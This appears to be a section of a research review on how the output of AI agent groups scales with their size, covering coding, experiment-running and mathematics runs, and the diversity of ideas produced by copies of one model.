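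The extra agents helped most of the models very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more than six times as many tokens to gain one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 16 tasks. The researchers did not repeat the comparison without memory, so it isn't clear whether memory helps large teams more than small ones.

### Agents that bring their own computation

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of AI agents in which a manager divided unfinished software libraries among "engineers", all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each added engineer had its own allowance of 80 steps. When the maximum number of engineers rose from two to eight, the share of tests the code passed rose from 38.2 to 69.7 percent. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

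The first two engineers cost about $5 per percentage point and the later ones about $7, so returns fell slightly, although Liu and colleagues say that extra engineers brought proportional value. The improvement beyond four engineers came almost entirely from two large libraries with thousands of tests. On simple libraries the manager used only two engineers, whatever the maximum. This is still the clearest case in these experiments of more agents getting much more done. The job was divisible, the manager could leave agents idle, and each added agent brought extra computation.

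Other experiments with more agents had mixed results. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 raised the number of tasks that most models completed. But efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95 to 47 percent for o3-mini, because agents struggled to handle requests from so many partners in time. Larger open-source programming teams also produce more in total but less per member.

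The best evidence on recent models comes from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), which tested three generations of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, on building whole programs. One agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 helpers, and each run lasted until the agent considered the program finished.

Giving an agent helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. The gain was smaller than the average difference between two identical runs, about 7 points, but it appeared with every model generation. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well as one with helpers. A laboratory short of chips would therefore get more from these agents by having them write separate programs, provided it had enough programs worth writing.

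These gains also show how much Kim and colleagues' 45 percent threshold depends on a fixed budget. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 79.5 percent of the tests alone and 84.2 percent with helpers. The threshold refers to the share of tasks an agent succeeds on, which differs from the share of a program's tests it passes, but the helpers clearly did no harm even though the single agent was already strong.

On hard programs, much of the benefit seems to have come from extra checking. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, and helpers raised its score by 8.8 points. One added sentence, telling a single agent to examine a working copy of the program before writing its own, raised the score by 6.7 points. The sentence increased the cost by 50 percent, while the helpers increased it by 275 percent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping, the gain from helpers on hard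 programs shrank to 2.8 points. When an experiment compares a team with a single agent that checks its work too little, the gain attributed to parallel work can therefore include improvements that one agent could make alone.

### Which results fit Brooks's explanation

Brooks blamed indivisible tasks, the training of newcomers and the effort of fitting people's work together. Lyu and colleagues found a clear example of the third. On one benchmark, the hidden tests checked each part of a program separately, and after five minutes teams passed 47 percent of them and single agents 17 percent. On the other, the tests ran the whole program, so none could pass until an agent had written the file connecting the parts. Teams wrote that file after 11.6 minutes and single agents after 9.0, and the early lead disappeared. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams took 40 minutes to finish this benchmark and single agents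 took 39.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this effort depends on tools. When four agents worked on separate copies of the code and merged them at the end, they passed 24.6 percent of the tests, only slightly more than one agent's 20.7 percent. Four agents passed 46.2 percent in the researchers' own system, where they shared one copy and the system rejected an edit if another agent had changed any file that the editing agent had relied on. Better coordination tools nearly doubled the four agents' score, which is the kind of improvement Trammell has in mind when he describes a ceiling that technology can raise.

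Brooks's point that adding workers does not speed up an indivisible task could explain why teams did no better than a single agent on PlanCraft, but not why they did worse. They did worse largely because they had to split the budget that the single agent had to itself.

The exam discussions resemble Brooks's law, but the cause is different. The agents all answer the same question, so they have no separate pieces of work to combine, and their accuracy falls because they confuse or mislead each other, as a committee might. The amount of reading grows in line with Brooks's count of links between people, but the experimenters created those links by making every agent read every message.

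None of these experiments tests the law itself, because none adds agents to a project that is already late. Experimenters could test it by stopping a team halfway through a program that is behind schedule, copying the project, and adding agents to only some of the copies. This is unusually easy with software agents, since every copy can start from exactly the same half-finished code. The experimenters could also measure how much of the delay comes from training by giving some newcomers a full copy of an existing agent's history and others only the code.

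## Long runs with tens to thousands of AI agents

Longer runs in 2026 used far more agents than the largest short-task team, which had 32. One used 1,024 agents to write a single program, and another used about 10,000 to work on a single mathematical problem. In both runs, each extra agent added its own computation, as an extra copy of an AI researcher would.

A large group can beat a single agent without any cooperation. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty agents working separately will solve it, and a program that can check the answers will pick out the right one. A single agent might also catch up if it had twenty times as long to think. To show that cooperation helps, experimenters have to compare the group with separate agents that use as much computation. The two largest runs lack that comparison, but some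 smaller ones include it.

### A thousand agents writing one program

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) gave the same software tasks to different-sized groups of AI agents. The agents received a finished program that they could run but not open, and had six hours without internet access to write a new program that behaved the same way. Hidden tests measured how well they did. The researchers chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark. One was to reproduce pandoc, which converts documents between formats and has about 104,000 lines of code. The largest program, the interpreter for the PHP programming language, has 2.8 million.

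The agents choose their own work, with no lead agent to assign it. All of them run on GPT-5.6 Sol and get the same instructions, apart from an identification number. Each agent reads what the others have done, claims a piece of the program on a shared board, writes the code, compares the code's behaviour with the original program's, and merges it into the common codebase before choosing its next task. If two claims overlap, the agents resolve this by direct message. They also post confirmed facts and failed ideas so that other agents don't have to test them again.

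Every agent receives every note on the board, so Zhan and colleagues kept the reading manageable by limiting most notes to 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens. If 1,024 agents each post one such note an hour, each agent has to read about 25,000 tokens of notes an hour, which is a tenth of its context window. Ten thousand agents posting at the same rate would nearly fill the window every hour.

The table shows the share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed, and how many percentage points that share gained per doubling of group size since the previous row with a score.

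| Agents | Mean of five programs | Points per doubling | Pandoc | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | | 33.89% | |
| 8 | 20.68% | 0.5 | | |
| 32 | 26.52% | 2.9 | | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 1.1 | 50.94% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | | | 55.06% | 1.4 |

The mean rose by 1.35 points per doubling from 1 agent to 128, and pandoc accounted for more than a third of the increase. If pandoc's pass rate kept rising at its latest pace for ten more doublings, a million agents would pass about 69 percent of its tests.

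Zhan and colleagues report no repeated runs. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, two identical attempts at a whole program differed by about 7 points on average, so the 4-point gain from 128 to 1,024 agents could easily be chance. The 21-point gain over a single agent is probably too large to be chance.

### Why a pass rate is not an amount of work

These gains are small relative to the increase in headcount. A power law fitted to the five-program scores has an exponent of only 0.08, compared with 0.6 or 0.75 in growth models of AI research. The exponents are not directly comparable, because a pass rate does not measure how much work a group has done. Suppose a program has 100 features with one test each, and the first 50 features take an hour each while the rest take ten hours each. A group that does 50 hours of work passes 50 percent of the tests, and a group that does 150 hours passes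 60 percent, so tripling the work raises the score by only a fifth. The score can also jump when one small fix, such as correcting the output format, makes hundreds of tests pass at once.

A better comparison is how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score, because they have then done roughly the same job. On pandoc, the 128-agent run had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour checkpoint, the 32-agent run by the one-hour checkpoint, and the 8-agent run by the 90-minute checkpoint. The single agent took between two and six hours. If the 128-agent run reached 30 percent shortly before the half-hour checkpoint, it was between 4 and 12 times as fast as the single agent.

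It also had far fewer than 128 agents at that stage. To stop the agents from all claiming the same work, the researchers started one every 30 seconds during the first hour. About 60 had started after half an hour, and an average of about 30 were running over that period. A speed-up of 4 to 12 times from 30 agents corresponds to a returns exponent of about 0.4 to 0.7. One score on one program is weak evidence, and returns may be lower for much larger groups. Still, the same experiment gives an exponent several times higher when measured by time instead of pass rate.

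The gradual start also put the biggest group at a disadvantage. It took about an hour and three-quarters to get all 1,024 agents running, and 45 minutes before the end, the researchers told them to finish existing work and add no new features. The full group therefore had only three and a half hours for new work. A run of several days might show a larger benefit.

This experiment resembles the one Trammell proposed, but it omits his second round with better coordination tools, so it cannot show how quickly the parallelization ceiling rises.

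The comparison also cannot separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computation. The 128 agents ran for about 700 hours in total, which would take a single agent a month. Zhan and colleagues did keep the single agent working for the full six hours by prompting it whenever it tried to stop, so the groups did not win merely because it stopped early. But they did not test having 128 agents each write a whole program alone and then keeping the best program.

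Their examples from the logs do show agents cooperating. Eight agents agreed on how the parts of a molecular simulation program would connect, then wrote the parts separately. In a group of 32, one agent found a counterexample to a change that several others had approved, and they withdrew their approval until the author fixed the problem. Among 128, some agents chose reviewers with relevant experience and agreed on a standard procedure for merging code. Among 1,024, several became integrators, who merged other agents' work. An agent with finished code would ask a few integrators and give it to the first that accepted.

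It isn't clear how common these arrangements were or how much they helped. Some of the coordination also came from the agents' instructions, which explained how to claim work, when to send a direct message and when to merge. Those instructions may be why the lack of a leader did so little harm. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents can work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they struggle when they must work as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

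### Training agents to work as a group

The Agensh agents were given a page or two of instructions on how to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that such reliance on elaborate prompts was unlikely to last. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried training instead in *Avalon-M1*. One model plays both a chief executive and up to eight specialists, whom the chief executive can hire and fire. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the others' complete histories.

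During training, all the agents in an organisation receive credit according to its total reward, regardless of what each contributed. Over many runs, this should discourage loafing because organisations whose members do useful work should earn more, even though training reinforces an idle agent in a successful group as strongly as the agent that solved the problem. A time limit also encourages agents to work in parallel.

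The trained model scored higher as an organisation of agents than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, its score rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent with eight specialists. The gains were largest on knowledge work that agents could divide between them, and there was no gain on the coding benchmarks.

Training seems to have mattered a great deal. Nemotron 3 Super, which another developer trained from the same base model, scored lower as an organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. An experiment with untrained agents can therefore underestimate how well groups could perform. Some of the difference may come from familiarity with this particular message board rather than a general ability to cooperate.

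Zarov and colleagues also made the comparisons that the Agensh experiment lacks. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's gain. Eight agents working separately, with a selector choosing among their answers, scored about as well as the organisation on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from more computation, and separate attempts could produce nearly all of the improvement.

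Cooperation did save time. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time that the single agent needed, and in just over half the time that the eight separate agents needed. If all nine members were working, a threefold speed-up corresponds to a returns exponent of 0.5. Forecasts of AI progress are about how much research a laboratory completes in a year, so this speed-up matters even if one agent would eventually have found the same answer.

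How a group compares with a single agent also depends on the length of the task. On one benchmark with a 12-hour limit, organisations of agents fell behind a single agent at first because they spent time hiring and planning. Those with two or four specialists overtook it after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead. Experiments that stop after a few minutes include all the time a group spends setting up but little of the benefit.

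As training went on, the organisations became more hierarchical. On software-building tasks, the share of hires who led other agents rose from about 1 to 11 percent. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. The share of opening plans that gave each agent a component to write fell from 71 to 36 percent, and plans with separate building, testing and reviewing stages became more common. These changes look much like Brooks's remedies. No one had told the model to make them, so they presumably helped it earn more reward.

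A team also has to be a better use of a laboratory's computation than making each agent think harder. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

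### Groups of agents that run experiments

Writing a program to match an existing one involves little scientific discovery. In other experiments, which are closer to AI research, agents propose a change, test it, and keep it if the score improves. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) used nine agents. Three analysts proposed experiments and the other six agents ran them. The agents criticised one another's proposals before using computing time on them. They formed teams around promising directions and regrouped when progress stalled.

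One of their tasks was to improve the code that trains a small language model, with five minutes of training per experiment. The score was the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The group reached 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65.

Gao and colleagues counted experiments, not hours, so the result does not mean that nine agents worked 1.9 times as fast as one. The group also used more tokens to think about each experiment, and a single agent that thought longer before each test might have closed some of the gap. The comparison is relevant to a laboratory that has plenty of chips for running agents but few for experiments.

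Both then continued from a program that the group had already improved. Over 93 experiments, the group made seven more changes that lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, while the single agent found no improvement in 100. One of the seven only corrected the starting score for random variation, so these figures slightly overstate the group's success. But the single agent's 100 proposals never included the first of the seven, a change to the order of two operations inside the model.

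To test whether cooperation was responsible, Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system while keeping the number of experiments the same.

| Version of the group | Language model (lower is better) | Cell communication (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.9777 | 0.924 |
| Teams fixed in advance, results shared | 0.9833 | 0.628 |
| Agents cannot see each other's results | 0.9833 | 0.435 |

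On the second task, predicting how cells signal to one another, isolating the agents more than halved the score. On the language model task, agents that shared everything but could not change teams did no better than agents that shared nothing. Each setup was scored only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. A protein-prediction task gives firmer evidence that the group did better than one agent with the same number of experiments. Over three runs each, the group averaged 0.838 and the single agent 0.809, and scores varied by about 0.005 between runs.

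The group's speed also depended on the number of GPUs. On the language-model task, two GPUs cut the time per experiment by a factor of 1.52 and four by a factor of 2.18. The gains were less than proportional because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. These figures suggest that the extra GPUs did not shorten about 30 percent of the original time. If so, even unlimited GPUs would make the group only three to four times as fast, unless the agents also reasoned about more experiments at once.

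*AReaL-RSI* also tested sharing. Four agents each tried to speed up the same small GPU programs under three arrangements: working separately, sharing their experience, or sharing it while taking on different research roles. With the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, sharing alone produced final programs that ran 1 to 16 percent faster than those of separate agents. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, it helped on one program but made the results 31 and 13 percent slower on two others. Sharing with different roles gave the best result in all seven cases where the agents produced a working program.

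These runs weren't repeated either, but seven wins out of seven are unlikely to be luck alone. The comparison also holds the number of agents constant, unlike the framework's main results, in which a team of researchers with an hour each beat a single agent with one hour. This comparison and the language-model result in *AUTOSCIENTISTS* together suggest that agents gain more from one another's findings when something keeps them working in different directions.

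### Progress that stops and starts again

Adding agents may appear to stop helping for reasons unrelated to their number. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four separate agents and a team of four that could see each other's solutions, all with the same total budget on each task. The team also restarted three times, keeping only its best solution and discarding every agent's history. The table gives averages over three runs.

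| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated chip (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Algorithm problem (score) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents beat one on three of the four tasks, even though each had only a quarter of the money. They benefited from having several independent tries. On short tasks, by contrast, fixed-budget teams often lost to a single agent. The separate agents' progress slowed in the second half of the budget, when they improved their contest score by only 1.2 percent.

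Communication did not prevent the slowdown. Before its first fresh start, the team was 13 percent ahead of the separate agents on the algorithm problem at the same cost, but slightly behind them in the contest. Tan and colleagues traced the slowdown to the agents' long histories. As a session went on, agents reasoned less and made smaller changes. The team's changes shrank from about 150 lines at a time to 30. Once the agents forgot their earlier attempts, they made large changes again and the score rose.

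In the table, only the team gets fresh starts, so the comparison cannot show how much the team itself contributed. In a second, fairer test, the researchers took one stalled contest run of each kind and let the agents make 30 more proposals, either with or without their histories.

| Stalled run | Gain if agents continue | Gain after a fresh start | Approximate final score after a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
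| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | 920,000 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1,053,000 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | 1,040,000 |

The team gained the most in percentage terms, but it started from a lower score than the separate agents and finished slightly below them. With only three repetitions, whose results varied widely, the test is weak evidence that communicating agents benefit more from a fresh start than separate ones. All three kinds of run benefited from a fresh start, which cost little more than half as much as continuing.

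An experimenter who saw only the flat curves might have concluded that the problem had no room for more parallel work, when the agents mainly needed to forget what they had been doing. Plateaus in larger groups could have equally simple remedies, so a plateau alone does not show that a group has reached the parallelization ceiling.

Fresh starts and a shared record of experiments, which helped in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, could both be useful if the most valuable thing for agents to share is the best solution so far. Tan's agents always kept that solution, while the isolated agents in *AUTOSCIENTISTS* had no access to other agents' solutions.

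### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest run was on a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents a proof that they can when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. An unreleased model found the proof, and the company also published a version that a computer can check line by line.

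The group that found it had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The agents cannot all have been in direct contact with each other. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at most one pair in 18 exchanged any messages. On average, each agent sent about one message every 20 minutes over the 88 hours. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens of output per message, so they probably spent most of their effort on their own work.

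People at OpenAI made several decisions that shaped the result. They assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and to some easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

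Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Agents could communicate only within their own group, so staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. A better version of the model became available during the run, and OpenAI switched the agents to it.

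The final group had more agents, but it also had the Euler solution, ideas from other groups and a better model, so it is impossible to say how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI did not run a single agent or a smaller group with the same help. Its account also does not give the number of agents whose work ended up in the proof, which could be a few dozen or thousands.

A single agent with the same total computation would not be a practical comparison, because at 100 tokens a second it would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. A more useful test would be to give the same model, prompts and Euler solution to 1,000 agents, and separately to 10,000 agents that could not communicate. If the smaller group took 100 hours, most of the extra agents would have added little. If the group without communication failed, communication would account for much of the success.

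The run counts against the strongest version of the argument from Brooks's law, that a group this large would achieve almost nothing because its members would spend all their time coordinating. It also shows a benefit of spreading agents over several problems, because the Euler solution came from a group that was not working on Navier–Stokes. But the agents could build on the Euler solution only after it was found, and they then needed up to 38 more hours to finish. Ten times as many agents might have shortened each stage, but the second would still have depended on the result of the first.

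Much smaller groups have also made important discoveries. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, coordinated about sixty agents on a problem about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Mathematicians had previously proved that about 42 percent of certain zeros of the function lie on a particular line. The agents raised the proven share to more than 66 percent while writing about 31 million tokens of mathematics, a four-thousandth of the output in the Navier–Stokes run. The problems are too different for this to show that sixty agents are enough, but the number of agents is a poor guide to a result's importance.

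### When nobody can score the work automatically

Most of these tasks can be scored quickly and reliably. The Agensh agents could compare their program with the original at any time, and the research groups could measure running time or the quality of a trained model. Automatic scoring makes large groups much more useful, because one good result among a thousand bad ones is easy to find. It also reduces the harm from mistakes, since a change that fails the test doesn't have to mislead the other agents.

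The Navier–Stokes run was harder in this respect. Software can check a finished proof, but agents cannot use it to find out whether an unfinished approach is nearly there or hopeless. That may be one reason people had to redirect the groups and decide which ideas to pass on. Checking the final proof still took little time compared with finding it. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into a form that a computer could check and verified it in 17 hours.

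Many research questions have no such check. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field or topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth.

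Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Adding agents to such a project would mostly add to the results waiting for review. Computer-checked proofs and reviews by other agents could replace part of this work, but it is still uncertain how much, and how many errors agent reviewers would miss. Until they do, the number of agents a laboratory can use on such questions may depend more on how quickly someone can tell which results are right than on how well the agents coordinate.

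## Whether copies of one model think too alike to find new ideas

The usual explanation for why large human teams lose originality is that people who start out thinking differently have to reach agreement or protect their careers. Copies of an AI researcher have no careers, but they start with the same knowledge, habits and blind spots, so a thousand of them might all produce the same ideas even without pressure to conform.

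### How many independent members a group is worth

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. Asking ten members of one family how they will vote reveals less about a town than asking ten strangers, because relatives tend to agree. The effective team size is the number of independent members that would supply as much information as the actual, correlated ones. For *N* members whose judgements have a correlation of *r* with one another,

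effective team size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

If each judgement has variance σ², the average of *N* judgements with pairwise correlation *r* has variance σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*, and the average of *n* independent ones has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula for effective team size.

Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent agents (30/15.5). As the group grows, its effective size approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so at 0.5 it never exceeds two.

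| Correlation (*r*) | 5 agents | 30 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose two agents each answer 60 percent of questions correctly. Both would be right on 36 percent of the questions if they were independent, but on 48 percent at a correlation of 0.5. Some of this overlap would appear in any group, because everyone tends to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. A high correlation is therefore only partly evidence that the members think alike. The ceiling also depends on *r* staying the same as the group grows.

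### Thirty agents answering the same question

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured effective team size in groups of 1 to 30 agents. Most groups ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents answered four-choice exam questions, graduate-level science questions in the same format, and arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, agents in the debate condition read the other agents' answers, those in the self-correction condition reread only their own, and those in a third condition read answers to unrelated questions.

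When agents debated, the group's effective size levelled off at about 1.2 on both kinds of multiple-choice question and 1.8 on arithmetic. With either self-correction or irrelevant messages instead of debate, effective size on arithmetic grew to about 6 with 30 agents.

These figures measure how varied a group's final answers were. A group split evenly between two answers scores 2, and a group answering a four-choice question cannot score above 4. A group that agrees completely scores 1 whether its answer is right or wrong, so a low score is not always bad. One model that reasons at length before answering got 87 percent of the exam questions right on its own, and five debating copies of it had an effective size of 1.02, largely because they had little to disagree about.

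The extra variety on arithmetic didn't help much either. Accuracy rose from 10 percent to between 26 and 28 percent whether the agents debated or reread their own work, so the improvement came from taking a second look. Agents that did not debate gave more varied answers, but much of that variety was different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions, effective size leveled off in every arithmetic condition.

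When agents debated, mixing three model families raised the ceiling from 1.2 to about 1.9 on the exam questions and from 1.8 to about 2.9 on arithmetic. The improvement is real but small for a group of 30. On the exam questions, agents from different families still agreed almost as often as agents from the same family.

The study also fits the formula to human groups, including Ringelmann's rope-pullers, and finds much lower correlations among people. That comparison is misleading because the human figures measure lost output, while the AI figures measure repeated answers. A short question with one right answer is also a poor test of whether copies can find new ideas, since the best outcome is for all of them to give that answer.

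### Similar answers to open questions

Questions with many good answers are a fairer test of whether copies of a model think alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan. They scored similarity with software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote the same motto word for word.

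Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison, because two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But people also use clichés, and nobody had collected human responses to the same requests for comparison.

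In the original study's best-known example, models wrote metaphors about time, and their responses seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river, and the rest used a wide range of rarer metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

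A large collective can produce many different ideas even if its copies usually agree, as long as they occasionally draw from a long list of rare answers. Suppose each copy proposes the same obvious idea 80 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random from 200 unusual ideas. A hundred copies will propose about 19 of the unusual ideas, and a thousand copies about 126. Two copies chosen at random agree 64 percent of the time. Under the formula, with *r* at 0.64, the thousand copies count as fewer than two, although they have proposed more than a hundred different ideas.

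Effective team size is therefore a good guide when a group votes or checks its members' work, but it can greatly understate the group's ability to find something new. A search succeeds if even one copy has the right idea and someone can recognise it. However, 800 of the thousand copies in the example still waste their effort on the obvious idea, and no number of copies will find an idea that the model never proposes.

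### Research ideas from AI agents

It is harder to measure whether models cover the range of ideas that human scientists do. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had agents generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. They used five models and five ways of organising the agents, and always instructed the agents to be novel. Each idea started from five human-written papers on a related topic, and most of the agents could search for more.

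The agents' ideas in the same area were 7.5 percent closer together than human papers. Ideas from different models were farther apart on average, but combining models closed only about a third of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a narrower range of ideas than the other four models, which had between 8 and 35 billion parameters. Mathematics was the only one of the twelve fields where the agents' ideas were not narrower in range than the human papers.

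The agents also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers did. About 90 percent of their ideas included a method not found in the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent included a new research question.

Part of the difference probably comes from the study's design. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall between them, so such ideas end up more alike than the papers themselves. A later human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited just one of the five, so it could have little to do with the other four. A fairer test would ask human scientists for a proposal based on the same five papers. The shortage of new questions is more convincing evidence, although it too may partly reflect a task that starts from existing papers.

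A collective's pool of ideas could shrink even if each idea looked original. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that scoring ideas for novelty one at a time cannot detect this. It describes a blind comparison in which reviewers rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, although the agent often repeated itself. In a later study that carried out both kinds of idea, the agent's ideas did not keep their high novelty ratings.

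Some evidence also points to variety. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents that carry out whole empirical studies as varied in their methods but consistent in their empirical results. This does not conflict with the results of Tang and Yang, because choosing different methods for a given question is easier than choosing different questions.

### Team size and novelty in simulated science

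Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, tested the effect of team size with a system called VirSci. They gave each agent the publication record and research interests of a real scientist. A team leader invited collaborators, and the team discussed a topic, proposed ideas, voted for the most novel and wrote an abstract. Novelty peaked with eight members and five rounds of discussion.

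VirSci's result is hardly consistent with the 2019 finding that small teams do more disruptive work, though the VirSci paper says it is. In the 2019 study, most of the decline in disruption occurred between one and ten authors, while VirSci's scores mostly rose over that range. The VirSci result looks more like another pattern in the 2019 data, where unusual combinations of sources became slightly more common up to about ten authors and then much rarer.

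The VirSci score is also an odd measure of originality. It rises when an abstract differs from earlier papers, but also when the abstract resembles later papers and when those papers have many citations. The score correlated at 0.52 with human ratings of novelty on 200 abstracts, so it partly reflects what people consider novel. But it gives agents higher scores for proposing what other scientists were about to do anyway, and an idea that nobody else would have had for ten years could score badly.

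Larger teams did not bring the same benefit in later systems. *Dynamic Knowledge Exchange and Dual-diversity Review* (2025) reports no significant improvement when a team grew from four agents to eight. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), the share of ideas that were unique fell as teams grew from two agents to eight, and novelty showed no clear trend. A larger team can still produce more unique ideas in total, even if their share falls. If 90 percent of a small team's 10 ideas are unique and 60 percent of a large team's 40 are, the small team has 9 unique ideas and the large team has 24.

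Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) report an apparently much stronger effect in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They had groups of three to seven agents write proposals for AI research and estimated the number of distinct ideas in them. The estimated number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven.

Most of that fall comes from dividing by group size. Each group wrote one proposal whatever its size, and the estimate compares the proposals of 50 separate groups on the same topic. Without the division, the estimate is about 3.1 distinct ideas for groups of three and 3.3 for groups of seven. Larger groups were therefore no less varied, but their extra members added almost no variety. The low total is more worrying, because 50 groups that never communicated with each other produced the equivalent of only about three different proposals.

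The instructions mattered more than group size. The estimate was 8.1 when Chen and colleagues told agents to act as early-career researchers working as equals, and 4.7 when the agents were told to act as experts from different fields, although an AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality. Among agents working as equals, those playing senior researchers were more varied than those playing juniors, so seniority alone doesn't explain the experts' lower estimate.

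When agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's, discussions started from a wider range of ideas, and splitting the group into subgroups kept more criticism going later. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the discussion causes more of the loss of variety than the model does. But in their own tests, GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in the same narrow range whatever roles and structure they tried, which counts against that conclusion.

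### No measurements of disruption yet

The 2019 study measured disruption with citations. None of these experiments does, and no study seems to have done so for AI collectives. *Structuring Scientific Innovation* (2025) noted that existing systems for generating ideas did not assess how disruptive the ideas were, and proposed building the disruption index into them. But most work by large groups of agents is less than a year old, and citations to it will take years to accumulate. *AI-Driven Automation Can Become the Foundation of Next-Era Science of Science Research* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated research society that might produce citations sooner, but those citations would partly reflect what the model that wrote the papers tends to cite.

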